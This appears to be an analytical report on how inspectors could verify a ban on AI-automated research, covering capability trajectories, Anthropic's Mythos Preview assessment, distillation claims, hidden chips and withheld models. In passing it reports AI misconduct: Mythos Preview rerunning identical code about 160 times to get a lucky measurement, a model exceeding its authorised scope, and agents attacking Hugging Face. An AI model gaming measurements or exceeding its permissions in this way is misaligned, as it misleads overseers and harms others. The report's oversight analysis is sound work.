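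Outsiders can apply the method to public scores but cannot reproduce Anthropic's numbers. Using a Claude model for the analysis, the writer Ramez Naam converted the Mythos Preview score to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump. At least one converted score does not match Epoch's published figure, so the conversion may be faulty. METR's later ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic is near the bottom of the company's own range.

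### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards, but concluded that AI had not doubled its pace. It gave four reasons.

The most direct evidence is that people made the research advances behind the gains. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved to confirm that the models available at the time had given them no significant help. It concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. Anthropic says external reviewers received more detail, but the section it cites for this describes tests of the model's abilities by METR, Epoch AI and others. The section does not say who saw the details of the advances or whether they agreed with Anthropic's account.

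Interviews can give the wrong answer even when researchers are honest, because a researcher may remember having an idea but not how many of the experiments behind it an AI agent wrote and ran. Anthropic also refers only to "the gains we can identify" and doesn't say how much of the jump they explain.

The next reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would only show up in later models. This is true, and it matters to a company deciding whether one particular model is dangerous, but it doesn't help determine whether AI caused the bend. If an earlier Claude model had done the research, the developer would still have broken a ban on automated research.

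Anthropic also argues that AI speeds up progress less than it speeds up work. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But promising ideas still need large experiments, and compute limits how many of those the company can run. Anthropic estimates that the resulting speedup in overall progress is less than twofold, and that a twofold speedup would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold.

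Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort gives a rough check, again with equal weights for labour and compute and with compute fixed:

| σ (how well labour replaces compute) | Effort with 4 times the labour | Effort with 40 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's estimate is close to the row for 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, a fourfold gain would already double research effort. Diminishing returns to effort could still keep progress from doubling, but Anthropic publishes neither its formula nor its values. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, his figure implies that doubling progress would take a five- to sixfold gain, which is not far above what the staff reported.

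The fourfold figure is doubtful. It came from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, and METR suspects the staff overestimated their gains. An overestimate would strengthen Anthropic's argument, because smaller productivity gains would speed up progress even less. The models that helped build Mythos Preview were also weaker, so they presumably raised productivity less than Mythos Preview did.

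Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic pieced together the full timeline. The company admits to some selection bias, since it checked only the claims in the model's favour. It would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed.

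These follow-ups are probably the best guide to how inspectors would have to work. They also suggest that attribution takes time, because people inside the company got it wrong in the first weeks even with every record available.

### Judgement from daily use

Anthropic based its overall verdict less on these reasons than on the experience of its staff, who had used Mythos Preview extensively. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The official in charge of the scaling policy made this judgement after talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic supported the judgement with published examples of the model's failures, including one in which Mythos Preview reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher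 or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three months' work on its supporting software.

Small surveys of this kind are weak evidence. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. That objection applies to any argument that starts from whether a model can replace a researcher, as much of the case for Mythos Preview did. Anthropic considered whether narrower skills could greatly speed up its research, but thought this unlikely and expected staff to notice if it happened.

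Anthropic held its conclusion about Mythos Preview "with less confidence than for any prior model".

### The models that followed

Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, scored 1.0 points above the old trend, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend in May, and its *System Card* (2026) states that it did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier.

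The return to trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Opus 4.7 came too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development. Both Opus models also scored below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left them out of the frontier and they didn't affect the slope ratio.

In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend. In the card for that model, Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration but called the picture inconclusive. Then came Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 1 September. Each card refits the whole index, so the same model can have a different score in each:

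| Model | Score in the July card (95% interval) | Score in the September card (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between the two cards, although the model was the same. That drop is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the September column. The estimate of the old trend also fell, from 15.7 points a year in the Mythos Preview card to 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card, presumably because Anthropic had added data in between.

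Anthropic now thinks Mythos Preview raised the whole trend line once, and that progress then continued at the old pace. The later scores fit this fairly well. If the pace had doubled in April and stayed doubled, a model on the new trend would have been about 11 points above the old line by September (the original 5.8 plus 5.5 from five months of extra progress). According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was above the line by about as much as the company's other recent models of that class. But the interval for Mythos 5.1 reaches 7 points above its central score, so a sustained acceleration remains possible.

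The two-line test also handles a single jump poorly when progress then returns to its old pace. The test can represent the jump only as a steeper slope, so it would exaggerate the acceleration until enough later models had come out, which took about five months in Anthropic's case.

For the September card, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and ten working days of access to the model. Mythos 5.1 did much better than its predecessors on a task to speed up the training of a small language model. METR considered this result consistent with an above-trend increase in specific skills useful for AI research, though Anthropic may have trained its models on similar tasks. METR thought the model was still below expert level in research judgement and probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several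 weeks.

A general index understates this kind of progress, and there may be more of it inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the unreleased Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead on the index but improved sharply on a test of how well a model could stand in for a researcher.

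### A quarter of the research

Anthropic also measures automation directly by rating research tasks, and in September 2026 it published the ratings as the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI did at least large portions of it under close direction, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

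IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Using Claude saves much labour, but a verifying party could hardly accept a rating made by the accused party's own model. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could build similar indices with outside validation.

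If the February figure is roughly right, it supports what the researchers said in their interviews. The first version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February, when Claude led almost none of the company's research. Claude may still have helped a good deal at lower levels.

The trajectory shows little sign of the later rise in Claude-led work. Between February and August, the share of work that Claude led went from almost nothing to a quarter, while the index jumped once and then returned to its old pace. A rough calculation suggests why. If Claude took over 26% of the work entirely and the staff spread their time over the rest, they would get through 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. With compute fixed, research effort would rise by 15% if σ is 0.5 and by 17% if it is 2.58. In Ho and colleagues' data, better methods supplied about 54% of the frontier's yearly gain, so overall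 progress would be 8 to 9% faster. On a trend of 14 points a year, that adds a little over one point, much less than the nine-to-eleven-point width of the intervals around Anthropic's latest scores.

The true effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it does lead and check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

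Another explanation is that a developer may need the threefold yearly growth in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues estimate to maintain its rate of progress. The AI systems then supply effort that would otherwise have to come from more staff and chips, and the trajectory does not steepen. Anthropic's account fits this explanation. In the September card, it called internal use of recent models a key factor in "maintaining the current rate of progress" and saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate.

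The gain may only be enough to keep progress on trend, as IFP noted of full automation. A party could therefore violate a ban by automating a quarter of its research and still show an ordinary trajectory.

The 26% figure is for August, and the models Anthropic built with that much help may not have been released yet. The company acknowledges that a very recent acceleration would be hard to detect with its internal measures.

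### What an inspector would have needed

The capability trajectory raised the right question and gave Anthropic a reason to interview its researchers. Anthropic answered the question using those interviews, follow-ups on individual claims and its own experience of using the model. A verifying party with only the index scores could not have answered it.

It would also have had to take Anthropic's word for most of the answer. The details of the advances and many of the company's internal measures of acceleration remain secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did draw on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for research acceleration, but it covered the February report and does not apply to Mythos Preview. In the September assessment, METR said it had not set out to verify claims about Anthropic's thresholds or check how the company turns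 productivity into progress.

Outside verification matters more because Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. If AI had doubled the company's pace, that would have crossed a threshold in its own policy. Under an agreement, the same finding could lead to sanctions, which would give staff stronger reasons to credit a colleague with an idea that came from a model. Interviews alone would then be too weak, so inspectors would also want records from the time showing who proposed the idea, which agents ran the experiments and who chose the next ones.

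At least one company may provide access of that kind. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its employees. A useful early task for them would be to check from the records how much of the jump at Mythos Preview the human advances explain.

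## What besides automated research could explain a faster trajectory?

Anthropic attributed its jump to advances by its own researchers. A verifying party would have to consider that explanation and several others before it blamed automated research. If an agreement bans only automated research, a party can lawfully speed up in at least five ways:

- Its researchers discover a better method themselves.
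- They adopt a method that someone else has published, or build on another developer's open-weight model.
- They train on better data. One supplier of training data, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.
- Their models use more computation for each answer.
- They train on tasks that closely resemble the tests.

A party could also speed up by using undeclared chips, or by stealing another developer's methods or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An agreement would presumably forbid these too, but they are different offences from automated research and need different remedies.

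An agreement could either allow or prohibit distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reported that even the US agencies that accuse Chinese companies of abusing the technique call it "legitimate and useful". The easiest rule to check would probably allow distillation but require the party to name the teacher model, so that the verifier could include the teacher's help in the expected gain.

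### Reasoning models

The clearest acceleration in the public record seems to have come from human researchers. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, OpenAI's best score rose by 2.9 ECI points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, or about 2 points a year. It rose by 21 points in the following 12 months, for a slope ratio of about 10. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but even at the bottom of its 90% interval the ratio would be 3.5, well above the threshold of 2.

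If a ban on automated research had been in force at the time, the faster trajectory would have raised an alarm that was almost certainly false. GPT-4 had a time horizon of only a few minutes, and GPT-4o's was only slightly longer. These models could help with code but could hardly have run a research programme.

One useful clue for inspectors would have been that the gain was confined to reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, scored five points below o1, which was two months older. Another clue was that other developers soon made the same change. Google and DeepSeek had reasoning models in the table by January 2025, and Anthropic by February. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) attribute this quick catch-up to the method being new and still giving large gains for little compute.

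These clues show that the gain came from a single technique, training models to reason, but not whether a person or an AI system proposed it. The scores would have looked the same in either case.

Reasoning models, a human discovery, produced a jump in capability and then almost two years of faster progress. A lasting increase in pace therefore does not by itself show that research has been automated.

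### What DeepSeek declared

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the kind of figures an agreement might require developers to declare, though DeepSeek has made no declaration under any agreement. It reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower networking. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could do this work in 57 days.

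According to the report, these figures exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. They also appear to exclude the training of an R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

The compute figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to V3's design and gets about 2.5 million hours, close to the declared total. However, the estimate relies on DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but outsiders can't confirm the token count. If the true count were twice as high, the training would have taken about twice the compute, and the estimate would still have matched the declared total.

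V3 was also an ordinary improvement on DeepSeek's own previous models. It scored 8.5 ECI points above V2, which came out less than eight months earlier. With Ho and colleagues' central values, better methods would explain 4.5 of those points. A 2.7-fold rise in training compute would explain the rest, which is about how much frontier training compute grows in that time. V2's score is uncertain by several points, so this is only a rough check.

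Much of the surprise at DeepSeek-V3 came from comparing the cost of one training run with American companies' total spending. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. V3 came out six months later, and developers who follow can usually match an older model for much less.

R1, released 25 days after V3, is the harder case. DeepSeek built it by training V3's base model further, which cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, but the extra compute and 25 days of normal progress explain only 0.7 of those points. R1 therefore performed as if it had more than four times the declared compute.

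Some of this gap has innocent causes. R1 uses more computation for each answer, and DeepSeek must have begun work on it well before V3 came out, since V3 learned from a model in the same series. DeepSeek attributes the rest to a better training method, which rewarded the model for correct answers instead of teaching it to copy reasoning examples that people had selected.

### Claims of undeclared chips

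Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The estimate is consistent with the V3 report, because DeepSeek could have trained the model on 2,048 of those chips. Training V3 would have used 0.6% of a fleet that size's chip-hours for one year, leaving plenty for the research that the report excludes.

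Other claims concern chips that DeepSeek could not lawfully have bought. All of them rest on sources that outsiders cannot check:

| Date | Claim | Stated basis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI | Patel and colleagues say that such claims confuse H100s with Hopper chips in general |
| June 2025 | H100s bought after the US ban, though far fewer than 50,000 | Three unnamed sources and a US official | Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s |
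| December 2025 | Several thousand smuggled Blackwells, the generation after Hopper | Six unnamed sources | Nvidia said it had no evidence of the fake data centres described |
| February 2026 | A new model trained on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia | A US official who would not say how the government knew | Nvidia declined to comment |

Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* reports Wang's claim. Tom's Hardware and Asia Times relay the June 2025 Reuters report and Nvidia's reply. The December claim came from The Information, and The Decoder reported it along with Nvidia's answer. The February claim is in ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

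Smuggling is common enough to make such claims believable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The estimate does not show which companies have the chips. It also excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally permit. An agreement would also have to count these rented chips.

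DeepSeek's trajectory gives little support to the claims about Blackwells. From R1 in January 2025 to V4-Pro in April 2026, its best score rose by 7.6 points a year, about half the frontier's rate. It then rose by 5 points in 14 weeks with a new version of V4 Flash. If DeepSeek did train V4-Pro on thousands of smuggled chips, a verifying party that watched only the trajectory would have missed it. That party would have investigated R1, though DeepSeek reports that R1 used modest compute and a new method.

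DeepSeek may also have had lawful help that a declaration of chips and staff would leave out. Nvidia gave it technical support to get more out of its H800s, according to a US congressman's letter described in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

### The distillation accusations

Soon after R1 came out, the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from their models. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI. In September 2025, DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text. The denial doesn't cover other companies' models or anything that DeepSeek built later.

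One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was right, but that other laboratories had tried to replicate the method and their results suggested it was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. These replication attempts are the best evidence on either side because they test whether the declared method could have produced the gain.

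The accusations grew in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and in April White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026).

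On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) gives the details for each company. Moonshot allegedly collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI allegedly collected billions of tokens. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation.

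China's Commerce Ministry called US claims of malicious distillation groundless and said distillation is "a common practice" that American companies also use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Four of the accused companies, including DeepSeek, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

At least one detail in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* needs checking. The article says DeepSeek used American models, including Grok 4, to create training data for "R1 and R3". But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after both versions of R1 in Epoch AI's table, which lists no R3. The agencies may have meant later models, or the names may have been garbled.

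It is also unclear from the public evidence how much distillation helped. A few billion tokens can have a large effect late in training, even though V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion. Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek turned smaller models into reasoning models with about 800,000 examples, which would be about 4 billion tokens, assuming 5,000 tokens per example.

DeepSeek published a compute figure that fits the model's design and said that the figure excluded research. The public evidence does not establish how many chips the company has, whether it bought any of them illegally, or how much of its progress came from American models.

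### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation should leave some evidence, but the evidence varies greatly in how well it distinguishes that explanation from automated research. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Explanation | Most useful trace | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Training aimed at the tests | The gain shrinks on new, secret questions | Strong |
| More computation per answer | The gain shrinks when every model gets the same budget | Strong |
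| Stolen weights | The model's weights closely match the victim's | Strong if inspectors can see both |
| Distillation | Outputs resemble the teacher's, and the teacher's owner has records of the queries | Weak from outputs alone, stronger with records |
| Undeclared chips | Unexplained power use | Moderate for large sites, weak for small or rented ones |
| Published work by others | The gain follows a publication, and other developers gain too | Moderate |
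| Better data | Gains are concentrated in the skills that the data cover | Weak |
| Human discovery or stolen methods | None in the finished model | Very weak without laboratory records |

Similar outputs are weak evidence of distillation because two models may share phrases and mistakes after learning from the same AI-generated text on the web. The teacher model's owner can find stronger evidence by looking for coordinated accounts that send millions of similar questions. The accused party will object that the owner is a competitor, so inspectors would need to see the owner's records themselves. Even proof of distillation would not clear a party of automated research, since it could have done both.

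Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. A model cannot have learned from another that had not yet been released, unless its developer had early access. Moonshot's best score rose at a rate of 13.5 points a year from K2 in July 2025 to K2.6 in April 2026. It then rose 6.3 points in the three months to K3, about twice the earlier rate. K3 came out five weeks after Claude Fable 5, one of the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. That timing is consistent with distillation, but the faster gain could also have come from a larger training run or a better method. Similarly, a gain that follows a publication could still come from automated research, if AI agents read the paper and carried out the work.

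Uneven gains are a poor guide to the cause because several explanations predict them. If a party buys mathematics data, its models will improve most at mathematics. Automated research may also favour skills that a computer can mark, since the agents can then measure their own progress. R1's method, which people seem to have devised, also targeted mathematics and coding. Better data can also raise the whole index. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models to show what synthetic data (text written by other models) can achieve. The small Phi-4 scored 131.0 in December 2024, 2 points above Meta's much larger Llama 3.1-405B, although their intervals overlap.

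Power use can reveal chips but not what they are doing. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. An eight-chip server, the size the smugglers in the December report allegedly favoured, would draw about 11 kilowatts, and a party could spread such servers over many buildings. Chips rented abroad would not add to its power use at home. Inside a declared data centre, agents doing forbidden research may draw about as much power as agents serving customers.

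A verifying party could also freeze the monitored party's staff and compute and see whether the gains continue. Some improvement would be normal, so only its rate would be suspicious. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both took about the same training compute. Gains from distillation should slow as the monitored party's model approaches its teacher, and gains from a single discovery should eventually run out. But the gains from reasoning had lasted almost two years, which is far too long for a verifying party to wait. Gains from undeclared chips could also continue, because the freeze would apply only to declared ones.

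Inspectors could test a party's explanation for a faster trajectory by repeating the training at a small scale with the stated method and data. If the gain reappeared with compute use consistent with the party's declaration, there would be less reason to suspect undeclared chips or a hidden teacher model. Some gains appear only at large scale, so a failed replication would be weaker evidence than a successful one. Even a successful replication would not show whether people or AI systems had found the method.

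### What a gap can show

The expected gain depends on several declarations. The actual gain will exceed it if the declared compute is too low, or if the party has left out staff, a teacher model or a large data purchase that the agreement requires it to declare. A gap therefore suggests that a declaration may be false, but doesn't show which one. A gap can also appear when every declaration is true, because the party's researchers may have had a good idea that it could not have declared in advance.

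Ruling out the alternatives helps less than one might expect. Suppose a verifying party finds a gap that is clearly larger than the measurement error and assigns these invented probabilities to its main cause:

| Explanation | At first | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 10% | 25% |
| Undeclared chips | 20% | 0% |
| Undeclared distillation | 20% | 0% |
| Training aimed at the tests | 20% | 0% |
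| Human discovery or better data | 30% | 75% |

In this example, the checks succeed as fully as they could. Secret questions show that the gain is real, and a replication shows that the declared compute and data are enough to produce it. These results make automated research two and a half times as likely as before, but a lawful cause is still three times as likely as automated research.

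## What if the strongest models are never released?

A verifying party can measure a gain only in models it can test, and developers often have stronger ones. Developers use new models themselves before selling them, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may keep a model to itself for its whole lifetime. Outsiders who rely on releases therefore see a late and incomplete trajectory.

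### What a delay does to the curve

At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, a developer that holds every model back for six months seems 7 points weaker than it is. If the delay stays constant, the released models follow the same curve as the internal ones six months later, so the slope ratio is unaffected but any alarm comes six months late. With the 5.7-point limit, the running-total test would take 17 months on average to detect a doubled rate, instead of 11.

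A delay that changes also distorts the slope. If C(t) is the capability of the best internal model and d(t) is the delay, outsiders see

R(t) = C(t − d(t))

When internal capability rises at a steady rate s, the visible rate is s × (1 − g), where g is the growth of the delay in years per year. A party that has doubled its internal rate can look normal if g is 0.5, meaning its delay grows by six months every year. The table starts from no delay and a normal rate of 14 points a year.

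| Time since the rate doubled | Internal gain | Visible gain | Delay needed to look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 points | 3.5 points | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 14 points | 7 points | 3 months |
| 12 months | 28 points | 14 points | 6 months |
| 24 months | 56 points | 28 points | 12 months |

A six-month release delay would hardly look suspicious, because a more capable model may need longer safety tests. A developer could even hide an acceleration this way unintentionally. Shortening the delay produces a false alarm. If a developer cuts its delay from six months to nothing over half a year, its visible rate of progress doubles even though its research hasn't changed.

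### Withheld models in 2026

There seems to be no systematic study of the delay between internal use and release, so the evidence comes from individual models.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February, and the company gave selected partners access in April. A verifying party limited to public products would have tested Claude Opus 4.7 instead. That model scored close to Anthropic's old trend, so the verifying party would have missed the jump that led the company to question its researchers.

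OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). That is a good reason to withhold a model, but withholding it leaves a gap in the public record whatever the reason. In the same month, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Outsiders could read the proofs but could not benchmark the model.

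Companies may withhold more of their strongest models in future. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One thought companies would distil their best model into cheaper ones for sale, partly because selling the best one would let rivals distil it. The models released to the public would then always be weaker than the best internal ones. Other interviewees mentioned factors that work against secrecy, including the revenue from selling the best model, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

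### Anthropic's internal models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best view so far of a gap between internal and public models. Anthropic gave METR its index scores for unreleased models, including three that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that these three finished training between July and October.

Including internal models changed the measured slope only a little. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the latest of them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, a change well within METR's margin of error. In a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compares two internal models on METR's graph with public models of the same dates. The internal models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is less than the error in a typical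 score and equals about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year.

Mowshowitz still thinks the internal models' scores rule out Anthropic's September claim that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. The public models alone would not rule it out. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds a break in late 2025 in the public ECI scores for Anthropic's models. The blogger suspects that Anthropic was later to adopt the large-scale training for reasoning that sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024. In that case the cause would be a method that people had already found.

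METR's access to the company helped it much more in explaining the acceleration than in measuring it. METR saw records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 members of staff. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It concluded that most of the acceleration in October 2026 was probably due to AI doing research and development, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This means nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began may be partly right.

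Outsiders have to take much of that explanation on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, says that the private account put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR had read both accounts, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

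### Getting access to a declared developer

Inspectors know that a declared developer exists, so they can ask for its internal models. They should ask about both unreleased models and internally deployed models, two groups that overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged work they do inside a laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can use them. It uses "unreleased models" only for models that few or no people outside the developer can use. Inspectors need to ask about more than the unreleased models that distort the trajectory, because a party could also break a ban on automated research with a model that anyone can buy.

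Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. An agreement could instead require a test when a developer first uses a model internally. The verifying party would then have a dated score for each model, regardless of how much later it was released.

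Developers worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* lists two remedies under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A capability test carries less risk than an embedded review because the tester can run the model without learning how it works. But testers cannot tell from the results whether the developer has handed over its strongest model. Inspectors would need records of all large training runs to check that no model is missing.

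In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's study of acceleration began earlier, under a separate arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

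That access could reveal a hidden model, how the company uses it and how much of the research the model does. The restriction on architecture could make it harder to check a claim that a gain came from a human design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot share publicly, so the evaluators would have to check the declared inputs for everyone else.

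ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report. He said publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is fairly strong against publication, but much weaker against showing the evidence to an inspector bound to secrecy. It regains some force if the inspector reports to a rival government.

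On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements focus on alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they did not. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This work would not give anyone a capability trajectory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The same restriction would seriously limit an inspector, because much of the evidence about who did the research at Anthropic came from interviews.

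Voluntary access also gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, they received more complete transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry would have less reason to worry about displeasing a developer.

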